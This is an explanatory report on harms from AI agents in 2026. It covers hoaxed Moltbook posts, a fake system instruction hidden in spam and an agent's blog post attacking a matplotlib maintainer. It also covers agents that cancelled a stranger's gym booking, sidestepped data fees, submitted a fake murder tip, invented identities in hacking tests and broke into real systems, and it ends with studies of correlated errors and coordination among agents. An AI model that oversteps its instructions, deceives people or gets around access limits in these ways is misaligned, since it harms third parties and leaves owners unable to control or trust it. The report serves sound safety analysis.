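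Harlan Stewart investigated the three most viral screenshots about private communication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his findings that two of the screenshots led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Brown writes only that the post may never have existed, and someone could also have deleted it.

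Anyone selling a messaging service for agents benefits if people believe that agents want to talk in private. According to Stewart, the bot that proposed a new language belonged to a man marketing such a service. *Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that an agent calling for private channels favoured an app its owner had made.

These links establish a motive, but not who wrote the words. An OpenClaw agent has notes on its owner's current projects, so it might promote the owner's app without being specifically told to. The owner could equally have dictated every sentence. Readers would be misled about the agent's independence either way, but only the dictated post would be deliberate deception.

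In the best-known example, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post and called the agents' behaviour "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". MIT Technology Review found that a human posing as a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026). The entertainment site Complex reports that a man named Peter Girnus claimed to be the author. Nobody has confirmed his claim, and it fits poorly with the explanation that the post was an advertisement for an app. The evidence that a human wrote the post is therefore stronger than the evidence that Girnus did.

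Some people demonstrated how easy it was to make such a post. Daily Dot describes an X user who published screenshots of himself telling his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

### How the press and public amplified them

The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Live Science quoted Stewart in its article, but its headline opened with a threatened "total purge" of humanity before giving the view of some experts that it was a hoax.

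Safety organisations also repeated the stories. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* listed the proposed secret language among "troubling agent behaviors". It also described an agent with the goal of saving the environment that spammed other agents with advice. When its owner intervened, the agent allegedly locked the owner out of every account until someone unplugged it. The newsletter warned that posts like these might be the result of pranks or human prompting. A reader asked in a comment whether there was any convincing evidence that the lock-out had happened.

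A similar scare occurred in 2017, when news stories claimed that Facebook's chatbots had invented a secret language. Fortune (2026) compares the two episodes and notes that the models' training data contain many human messages. People on Reddit often ask to continue a conversation in private, so a model imitating Reddit will sometimes do the same.

The screenshots also gave a false picture of what agents on Moltbook mostly discussed, and would have done so even if agents had written every anti-human post without prompting. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 137,485 posts from nine days on the site and counted 646 as anti-human, or fewer than one in 200. Pro-human posts outnumbered them by 21 to 1, and some of the anti-human posts were satire.

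### Why authorship was so hard to establish

The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies how manipulation spreads online, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the institute called the line between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous" and concluded that people could influence the content through several channels that the site's design could not block.

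An owner could write a persona file and then leave the agent alone, or tell it what to post on a particular day. A person could also skip the model and post through the site's API with an agent's key. During the database leak, outsiders could do this with other people's agents. In every case, the post appeared under the agent's name. Another Fortune article (2026) reports Stewart's view that the site probably held a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that humans had chosen.

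The title of NCRI's brief refers to "emergent adversarial and coordinated behavior". But if it is unclear who wrote the posts, a burst of similar hostile posts cannot by itself show that agents developed hostility or organised themselves. Li considers authorship easier to determine than NCRI did, and concludes from posting times that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

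Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* names accounts called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the site. Riegler, one of the researchers, says someone had instructed the agents to behave this way.

### What "When Agents Talk" counted

*When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), is the largest survey of harmful posts on Moltbook. The company collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories and assigned any post that fitted several to the most severe one.

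| Category | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Appeals to fear, false authority, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords and keys, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, no category assigned | Posts the model flagged but did not sort further | 513 | 0.22% |

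About 18 per cent of posts were harmful by this measure, but the manipulative category, which makes up 70 per cent of the harmful posts, is the least reliable. Experts at 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often about this category, which they warn may be too broad. Agents often discuss autonomy and obedience, so a harmless discussion can resemble a manipulative one. The malicious category is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed its posts.

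The categories are also a poor guide to whether content is true. The invented conversation that Brown describes would probably count as benign, and an accurate but frightening warning might count as manipulative. The 18 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of Moltbook that was disinformation.

Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, posted 7,179 messages in two spam campaigns on 31 January, equal to about 17 per cent of all the harmful posts. One campaign repeated the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans" in 5,295 posts, 4,999 of them within one minute. The other hid a fake system instruction in a friendly greeting to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts.

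10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. If so, they were a puppet cluster, meaning accounts that look independent but belong to one owner. One person with a script was enough to spread a slogan that claimed unity among agents. The slogan appeared in 5,295 posts, about eight times the number that Zhang and colleagues classed as anti-human. If their nine days of data included 31 January, they must have missed most of these posts or classified them differently, so counts of hostile posts depend heavily on how researchers treat spam.

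Small numbers of accounts were also behind some of the malicious posts. Two users wrote all the posts in a group predicting the collapse of civilisation, about 180 posts or 5.36 per cent of the malicious category. Another 112 users posted about 112 messages with links to cryptocurrency scams, roughly one each. These accounts could have belonged to 112 separate owners, or to one owner who registered an account for each link. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he could have registered a million agents in minutes (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*).

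10a Labs measured what agents could have read but did not examine whether any of them treated a false claim as true or followed a malicious instruction.

### Dating profiles without consent

False stories on Moltbook were mostly about agents in general, while those on MoltMatch were about particular people. MoltMatch is a dating site where agents make profiles and look for partners on their owners' behalf.

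In February 2026, the news agency AFP reported that an OpenClaw agent had created a MoltMatch profile for Jack Luo, a computer science student, and was screening possible matches. Luo had set up the agent to explore what it could do and later found the profile. He had not told it to do either, and he said the profile did not represent him accurately. But he had encouraged the agent to try out platforms for agents, so the profile was an unwelcome result of a broad instruction and probably involved no intent to deceive.

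AFP also found a profile that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. That is impersonation whether an agent collected the pictures or a person uploaded them, and anyone who contacted the profile would have been misled about whom they were meeting. Luo could change his agent's instructions or delete its account, but the model had no agent and depended on the site to remove the profile.

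### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The clearest case of an agent publishing a damaging story about a real person also dates from February 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project had set that task aside for new human contributors and required a person to take responsibility for AI-written code.

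The agent looked through Shambaugh's earlier work and published a blog post attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI and suggested he had rejected the code out of insecurity. The post combined real details of his contributions with motives the agent had no way of knowing. A reader who checked the details would have found many accurate and might have trusted the rest. The agent later posted an apology.

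At first, outsiders could not tell whether the owner had ordered the attack. The owner then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had supervised it very little, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. They also released its persona file, SOUL.md, which included an instruction for the agent to stand its ground when it believed it was right.

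The file makes this account plausible, because an agent with a combative persona, access to a blog and a rejected piece of work would not need much more to produce such a post. But an owner who had ordered the attack would also have reason to deny it, and an anonymous owner is hard to question. Whether or not the owner ordered it, a single agent was able to carry out the attack.

The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations from Shambaugh made up by an AI tool. The site retracted the article. The error occurred because the tool produced plausible quotations and the site failed to check them, with no hostile persona involved.

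### Swarms of AI accounts in politics

The same techniques could serve a political campaign. In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in the journal Science. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adjust to how people respond. Such groups would need little human supervision.

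Older networks of automated accounts often posted the same text many times, as Hackerclaw did, so platforms could find them by looking for copies. Accounts with separate histories and styles would be much harder to recognise. The main risk described in the article is that a swarm could create a false impression of consensus. People judge which views are normal partly by how many others seem to hold them, so a thousand fake accounts posing as neighbours might sway someone who would ignore an advertisement.

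The article argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), by Orlando, Ye and colleagues, describes a relevant simulation. It placed agents running an influence campaign in an artificial social network with other agents acting as ordinary users. When the campaign's agents could merely identify which others shared their goal, they coordinated almost as closely as when they held discussions and votes. This supports the claim that a swarm could organise itself with little direction. The simulation cannot show whether people would believe the campaign, since the network included none.

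In a disputed experiment on Reddit, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The forum's members did not know about the test. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft that the comments changed minds several times as often as those of typical human users, but they did not formally publish the results after the forum's moderators objected. The test suggests that AI comments can persuade people who have asked for counterarguments, but voters who haven't asked may be harder to persuade. The researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not operating on their own.

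Real political campaigns have used parts of this approach. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial influence service used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote content and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the account's political persona. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operation was close to the swarm that the Science article describes, although people chose the clients and the aims.

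In February 2026, after the warning appeared, OpenAI described a Chinese influence operation that it had learned about through one person's use of ChatGPT and that reportedly involved hundreds of human staff and thousands of fake accounts. This is evidence of large-scale deception with some help from AI, but an operation with that many staff is not an autonomous swarm. Neither company showed that the accounts changed an election result.

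The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that future manipulation campaigns may target the agents acting for people as well as the people themselves. For example, an owner who asks an agent to summarise the debate about a local vote might receive a consensus invented by a swarm of fake accounts, without ever seeing those accounts. The nearest live test is Zenity Labs' link experiment on Moltbook, but it had no political content, and the researchers did not measure whether any agent passed the posts' claims on to an owner.

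## Agents that exceed their instructions with no attacker involved

Jack Luo's unwanted dating profile came from a broad instruction. An ordinary request can also lead an agent to harm someone other than its owner.

Suppose an agent has to find a room for a meeting at ten on Friday, and a colleague has already booked the only one. The firm's calendar lets any employee delete any booking, but in practice nobody does, because people who want a room ask whoever has it. The agent uses its owner's account, so the calendar lets it delete the booking too. If the model selects actions only by whether the meeting gets a room, deleting the booking solves the problem.

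The owner's goal was legitimate and the agent had permission to use the calendar. The rule against taking a colleague's room was only a custom that the software didn't enforce. People follow many such rules because breaking them would be embarrassing or too much trouble. An agent isn't restrained by embarrassment, and it can try dozens of requests in the time a person takes to find the right menu.

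### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported what it said might be the country's first known autonomous cyberattack. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent's owner, Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses and was experimenting with OpenClaw. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

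Andrew first asked the agent to book a popular morning class. The agent reported that it had booked places months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. The gym's website showed members the limit, but the booking software did not enforce it, so a program could book any date by sending requests directly to the software's API, the interface meant for other programs.

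Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent about moving up. The agent found that the software would let it cancel other members' places. It tried this on the person at the top of the list and succeeded, which moved Andrew to third. IBTimes UK reports that he moved to first, but the agent wrote that he was third in a message quoted by Willison and in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*.

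When Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, the system returned an error. The agent apologised and said the member would have to rejoin at the back, behind Andrew. He then had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* compares the flaw to a common one called broken object level authorisation. The software lets a member cancel a booking without checking that the booking belongs to that member. This missing check is the best-established cause, because a person with some technical skill could have exploited the same flaw, and a single check would have stopped the agent regardless of which model it used or what Andrew typed.

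Accounts of the request differ, so it is harder to judge how much its wording contributed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says Andrew asked the agent to move him up, while IBTimes UK says he only asked whether he could move up. If he only asked a question, the agent could have described the flaw and let him decide. Even if he gave an order, most people would not think to add that the agent must leave other members' bookings alone.

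The model's behaviour mattered too. The agent described the cancellation as a test, but it cancelled a real person's place without knowing whether it could restore it. Another model, or the same model in another run, might have asked first. One incident cannot show how often Opus 4.6 would do the same.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency that advises Australians on cyber security, treated the case as an example of an agent finding a shortcut that its user had not explicitly approved (ASD, 2026). It did not suggest that Andrew had meant any harm. IBTimes UK reported that the criminal offences that might apply require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. It had seen no report of charges.

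### Agents in bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that American banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Some agents had reportedly acted beyond their instructions or phoned the banks' call centres.

Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Reuters confirmed only that major banks were blocking agents from operating in customers' accounts and making transactions, citing two people familiar with the matter. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

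A bank also can't easily verify the claim about instructions, because it can see logins, page requests and payments but not what the customer told the agent. An odd transfer could be the agent's mistake or what the customer wanted. The telephone calls are ambiguous for the same reason. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* notes that Muse can phone American businesses, so a customer who told it to get a card fee refunded might well have set off a call to the bank. A banking industry source told Reuters that access is not automatically unauthorised when the account holder has shared the login.

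Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, although it had begun blocking third-party agents. The table combines the bank policies reported by IBTimes UK with those in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

| Firm | Restriction | What the firm said |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms | It had not observed rogue agents |
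| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents that log in with customers' passwords | Such access is not safe |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions directly | Approved providers can still read limited data |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts | A person should be involved when money leaves an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | It blocks attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week |

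Axios also named Wells Fargo, which is changing its customer terms to restrict automated access, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

Schwab's figure is the only count here, and it is small compared with the more than 2.5 million downloads Muse alone had by then. But Schwab is just one firm, and it would not notice an agent that passed for a customer.

The restrictions themselves are weak evidence that agents misbehaved. On 13 October, nine days before the Axios report, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of the risk of "rogue agents", and the bank confirmed that it was already blocking outside agents. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a rival that pays more interest. Business Today describes this as a threat to the deposits that banks rely on for cheap funding.

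The security concern is still reasonable. A customer may want help with a budget, but the password lets the agent do almost anything the customer can do on the website, including send money. With a read-only connection, the agent can see balances and past payments but cannot make a transfer. Permissions are therefore the clearest problem in the bank cases. Without the customers' instructions or the agents' transcripts, nobody outside can tell whether vague wording or the models' training also played a part. (Who would pay for an unintended transfer is also unsettled.)

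### Complaints about hosted assistants

Users of hosted agents have described their experiences in more detail than the banks have. Complaints about Instinct's agent go back at least to August 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, has an entry dated 21 August based on a TechCrunch article about privacy and security concerns. The entry lists Instinct users and email account holders among those allegedly harmed.

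A Wall Street Journal article, republished as Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, describes an unwanted purchase by the same agent. Annica Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but then received an email confirming that the agent had bought a bikini. She attributes the purchase to the approval step covering credit cards, when the agent had paid with store credit.

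If she is right, Instinct had tied the safeguard to a method of payment when it should have covered any purchase. Her request to see alternatives clearly did not authorise the agent to buy one. The agent also booked her a dinner that clashed with her other plans, although it had access to them. At her request, it cancelled the table and got the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. Benning says the agent works perfectly about 90 per cent of the time.

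Another Instinct user, a venture capitalist in New York, wanted restaurant tables through the booking service Resy. Resy does not allow unapproved agents, but that rule alone did not stop his agent from checking for tables "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to CNN. Each extra check slightly improved his chances and took him almost no effort, but Resy's servers had to answer every one. Resy banned him, which gave him a reason to care about the load on its servers.

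Meta's Muse put a user's safety at risk. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story, reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" even though Robb knew nothing about the sale.

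Meta told Robb that the agent had shared his address because he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had put the address in a template for replies to buyers, but he thought the agent would check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer. The permission explains the disclosure, but not why the model told a buyer that Robb was there. Muse also broke an explicit instruction by offering another of his items for $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error.

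An agent with read-only access can still disclose private data. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, said that one of his two agents on Grok Bot, SpaceX's assistant, posted his bank balances to a company chat. That agent could read his bank accounts but not move money, and the other was connected to his company's Slack. He discovered the mistake when an employee sent him a screenshot. Mac said the agent had confused groups with similar names and handled an ambiguous instruction badly. The developers told him they had fixed the problem.

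People are more likely to report an agent's surprising failures than its routine successes, so these stories do not show how common such mistakes are.

### Unauthorised actions in safety tests

Laboratory tests provide complete transcripts and a known number of attempts, but often under conditions that ordinary owners would never create. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, found unauthorised behaviour during a routine test in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, turned off the developers' misuse filters, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

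In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
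|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Willison considers the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" when agents have open internet access and no filters. AISI had also not told the agents to keep their actions off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the agents believe that no permitted solution existed, which gave them more reason to look for one that was not permitted.

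Configuration does not fully explain the results, however. AISI says that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 also did it in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models did not do it at all. That points to something in the model, but the comparison is less clear than it looks. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. A weaker model might also have lacked the skill to attempt such actions. (Groups of agents have broken rules together in other tests too.)

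AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it found mixed evidence in the transcripts.

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both tests and everyday work by the company's staff. Some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

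Several models submitted forms on live websites when they should not have. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another test, Anthropic clearly told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to get around the instruction.

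In other cases, Mythos 5 deliberately worked around the fees that agencies normally charge for public data. It did this in one test and in one researcher's ordinary work, using access tokens that the agencies' websites supplied to visitors. As in the gym case, the data's owner had a rule about access that its software did not enforce.

In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a fake tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the murder. The tip claimed that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue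 AI incidents* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Haiku submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached investigators because the police website flagged it as spam.

Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes that Haiku was producing sample text and did not intend to deceive anyone. That is plausible, since the model had been asked to invent example tasks and filling in a tip form required making up a tip. But nothing prohibited it from submitting forms, and it had a live internet connection, so the sample became a false report to the police. The wording of the task explains more of the model's behavior here than in the gym case. Even so, a careful person with the same instructions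 would have known not to send invented evidence about a real murder.

### Evidence for a learned tendency

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that gets around an obstacle scores better than one that stops and reports it. The model could then learn to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence of this kind.

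Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation could have thought it was attacking a practice target.

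The false description of the test therefore explains much of the behavior, but Anthropic did not think it explained all of it. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. It also found that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and reported that earlier models had shown milder forms of both problems.

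Anthropic has also studied how training might produce such behaviour, using a model it deliberately misaligned. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that in simulations this model was more willing than Anthropic's production models to escape sandboxes and get around safety controls, yet could look largely normal in broad safety tests. The experiment shows that flawed rewards can have this effect, but Anthropic cautioned that it had not confirmed them as a cause of the real incidents.

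Serious cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. But the search could have missed cases, as an earlier one had, and it covered Anthropic's tests and training, not customers' agents. Anthropic also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI saw no clear sign of similar attacks outside testing, though Andrew's agent was in ordinary use when it removed a stranger from a waiting list.

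## How many agents can do the same harm without coordinating

Andrew's agent removed one stranger from one gym's waiting list. Thousands of agents could do the same on one morning without coordinating, if their owners asked the same model a similar question and each agent found the same missing check independently. The gyms would probably suspect an organised attack.

### Four explanations of one bad evening

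Suppose forty agents cancel dinner bookings at the same restaurant within ten minutes. The restaurant has already bought the food, so it loses the same amount of money whatever the reason for the cancellations.

| Explanation | Why the agents cancel | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | A reseller held forty tables under different names and drops the unsold ones | Accounts that share a payment card or login |
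| Common cause | A storm is forecast, and the agents share a default setting that cancels outdoor tables | Cancellations that follow the forecast, including by agents with no contact |
| Spread | A false message claims that the kitchen has closed and asks each agent to pass it on | A chain of messages, with each agent cancelling after it receives one |
| Coordination | The agents agree to cancel together so that the restaurant will drop its deposit | Proposals and replies, and agents that change their plans because of them |

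A common cause, such as a shared model, instruction or reward, can make many agents act alike without contact. Spread involves contact but doesn't require a shared aim, as with the message that passed through six agents in Microsoft Research's test. Coordination requires both contact and a shared aim.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The reseller's forty agents might coordinate on their owner's behalf, or a false message might start a boycott that agents then organise. Proof that one person owned all forty accounts would show who was responsible, but not whether the agents had exchanged messages.

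### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the best-known classification of harms involving several agents, distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and the result could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

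An experiment in the report shows how agents that each follow sensible rules can fail to coordinate. The researchers trained one driving model to make way for ambulances by moving right, as American rules require, and another by moving left, as they took Indian rules to require. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

As an example of conflict, the report cites GovSim, a test in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse of the resource in only 54 per cent of runs. Each agent could gain by taking a little more, and when one did, others often followed.

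In both miscoordination and conflict, agents do harm because they fail to cooperate, so a large harm involving many agents is weak evidence that they organised it. The boycott of the restaurant would count as collusion, but the false message about the kitchen isn't miscoordination, conflict or collusion, because it works through the agents' gullibility rather than their goals. Hammond and colleagues class such weaknesses separately as "risk factors". They also leave out risks that would be much the same with a single agent, which excludes many of the harms on today's platforms, including most of those from exposed control panels.

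The classification also requires knowing what the agents were trying to do, which is often unclear from the records. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so similar behaviour alone does not prove collusion.

### Testing for independence

Statistics offers a way to check whether a common cause is enough. Let A mean that one agent cancels its booking, B that another does, and C everything that could influence both without any contact between them. If C really holds all the common causes, agents that have no influence on each other satisfy

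P(A,B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)

Once we know C, the chance that both cancel equals the chance that one cancels times the chance that the other does.

Suppose the forecast is the only common cause and predicts a storm on one day in ten. Each of two agents has an 80 per cent chance of cancelling on those days and a 5 per cent chance on the rest, or 12.5 per cent overall. If their decisions were unrelated, both would cancel on about 1.6 per cent of days. With the shared forecast, both cancel on about 6.6 per cent, more than four times as often, which could easily look like coordination. But on storm days alone, both cancel 64 per cent of the time, which is 80 per cent of 80 per cent, so the forecast explains the whole pattern.

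Suppose instead the records show that each agent still cancels on 80 per cent of storm days, but both cancel on 75 per cent. The forecast can't explain the extra 11 points. The agents may be exchanging messages, or some storm forecasts may come with a wind warning that the investigator left out of C. Leftover dependence suggests coordination only to the extent that the list of common causes is complete, and investigators rarely have a complete list. Spread would also produce leftover dependence.

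If the investigator mistakenly includes the agents' own messages in C, an agreed plan counts as another common cause, and agents that organised a boycott could pass the test as uncoordinated.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a real example of models that don't coordinate but whose errors are still correlated beyond what the difficulty of the task explains. Nine models from seven model families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Because some pairs are harder than others, Kohli used disagreement among those people to measure difficulty, then calculated how accurate the models' majority vote would be if their errors were otherwise independent.

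The majority vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but it was right only 72 per cent of the time. Difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models voted separately and could not have coordinated, so C must have left out something else they shared, perhaps overlapping training data.

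### Cutting the agents' contact

A stronger test is to block contact between the agents and change nothing else, so that the forecast, the shared model and any unknown common cause remain. If the agents still cancel together, they didn't need contact to do so. If the pattern disappears, contact mattered. The investigator can learn this without listing every common cause.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Tampere University in Finland, described in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a storage space that each prompt presented as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, so neither could finish without the other's number. Nothing told the agents that others existed or that they all used the same storage.

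With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 of 50. When each agent had private storage, with identical instructions and tools, they succeeded in 0 of 50 runs in both versions. The agents still saved their own numbers every time and kept checking the storage, but never found their partner's number.

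The effect of shared storage also depended on configuration. The normal instructions included an ordinary clause telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing that clause while keeping the storage shared cut the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Agents looked once at the start, found nothing and didn't look again. Evidence that configuration caused a harm therefore does not rule out contact between agents as part of the cause.

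The experiment also produced some false signs of coordination. In one version, agents running GPT-5 nano read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs. Most were accidents. Several agents had saved work under the same obvious names, such as "calc" and "temp", then read back a value another agent had written over theirs. None of those runs produced a correct joint answer. A stricter count, which ignored names the reader had already used, left 2 of the 17.

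Cutting contact between agents stops both spread and coordination, so it cannot show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires evidence of a shared aim, and Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent saved its number for another agent to find. No one can rerun a past incident with the contact removed, so researchers studying Moltbook have to work from the records the site left behind.

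### Shared errors

Agents that make the same mistake at the same time can do far more damage in a day than agents that make it at different times. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of deleting an important file on a given day. On average, 100 will do so, whether or not their mistakes are related. But if the mistakes are related, the number on a particular day can be much further from 100.

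Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that each fails, and r the correlation between any two agents' failures, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. Each agent contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the total, and its correlation with each of the other n−1 agents contributes another r × p(1−p). Adding these up gives

variance = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

If the failures are independent, r is 0 and the variance is 99. The standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so there would be between 70 and 130 deletions on nearly every day. If r is 0.1, the part in square brackets rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to about 315.

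These figures could come from a shared fault that occurs on about one day in eleven. On that day about 1,090 agents delete a file, and on the other days none do. A company that prepared for 130 deletions would be overwhelmed, although no agent had contacted another. If failures were independent, running ten times as many agents would make the daily total vary less relative to its size, but with r at 0.1 this relative variation would be almost the same as before.

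*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured such correlations by comparing the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

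*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models asked to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

| Models | Task | Average error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
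| Leading models paired with small open-weight ones | Choosing the better answer | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |

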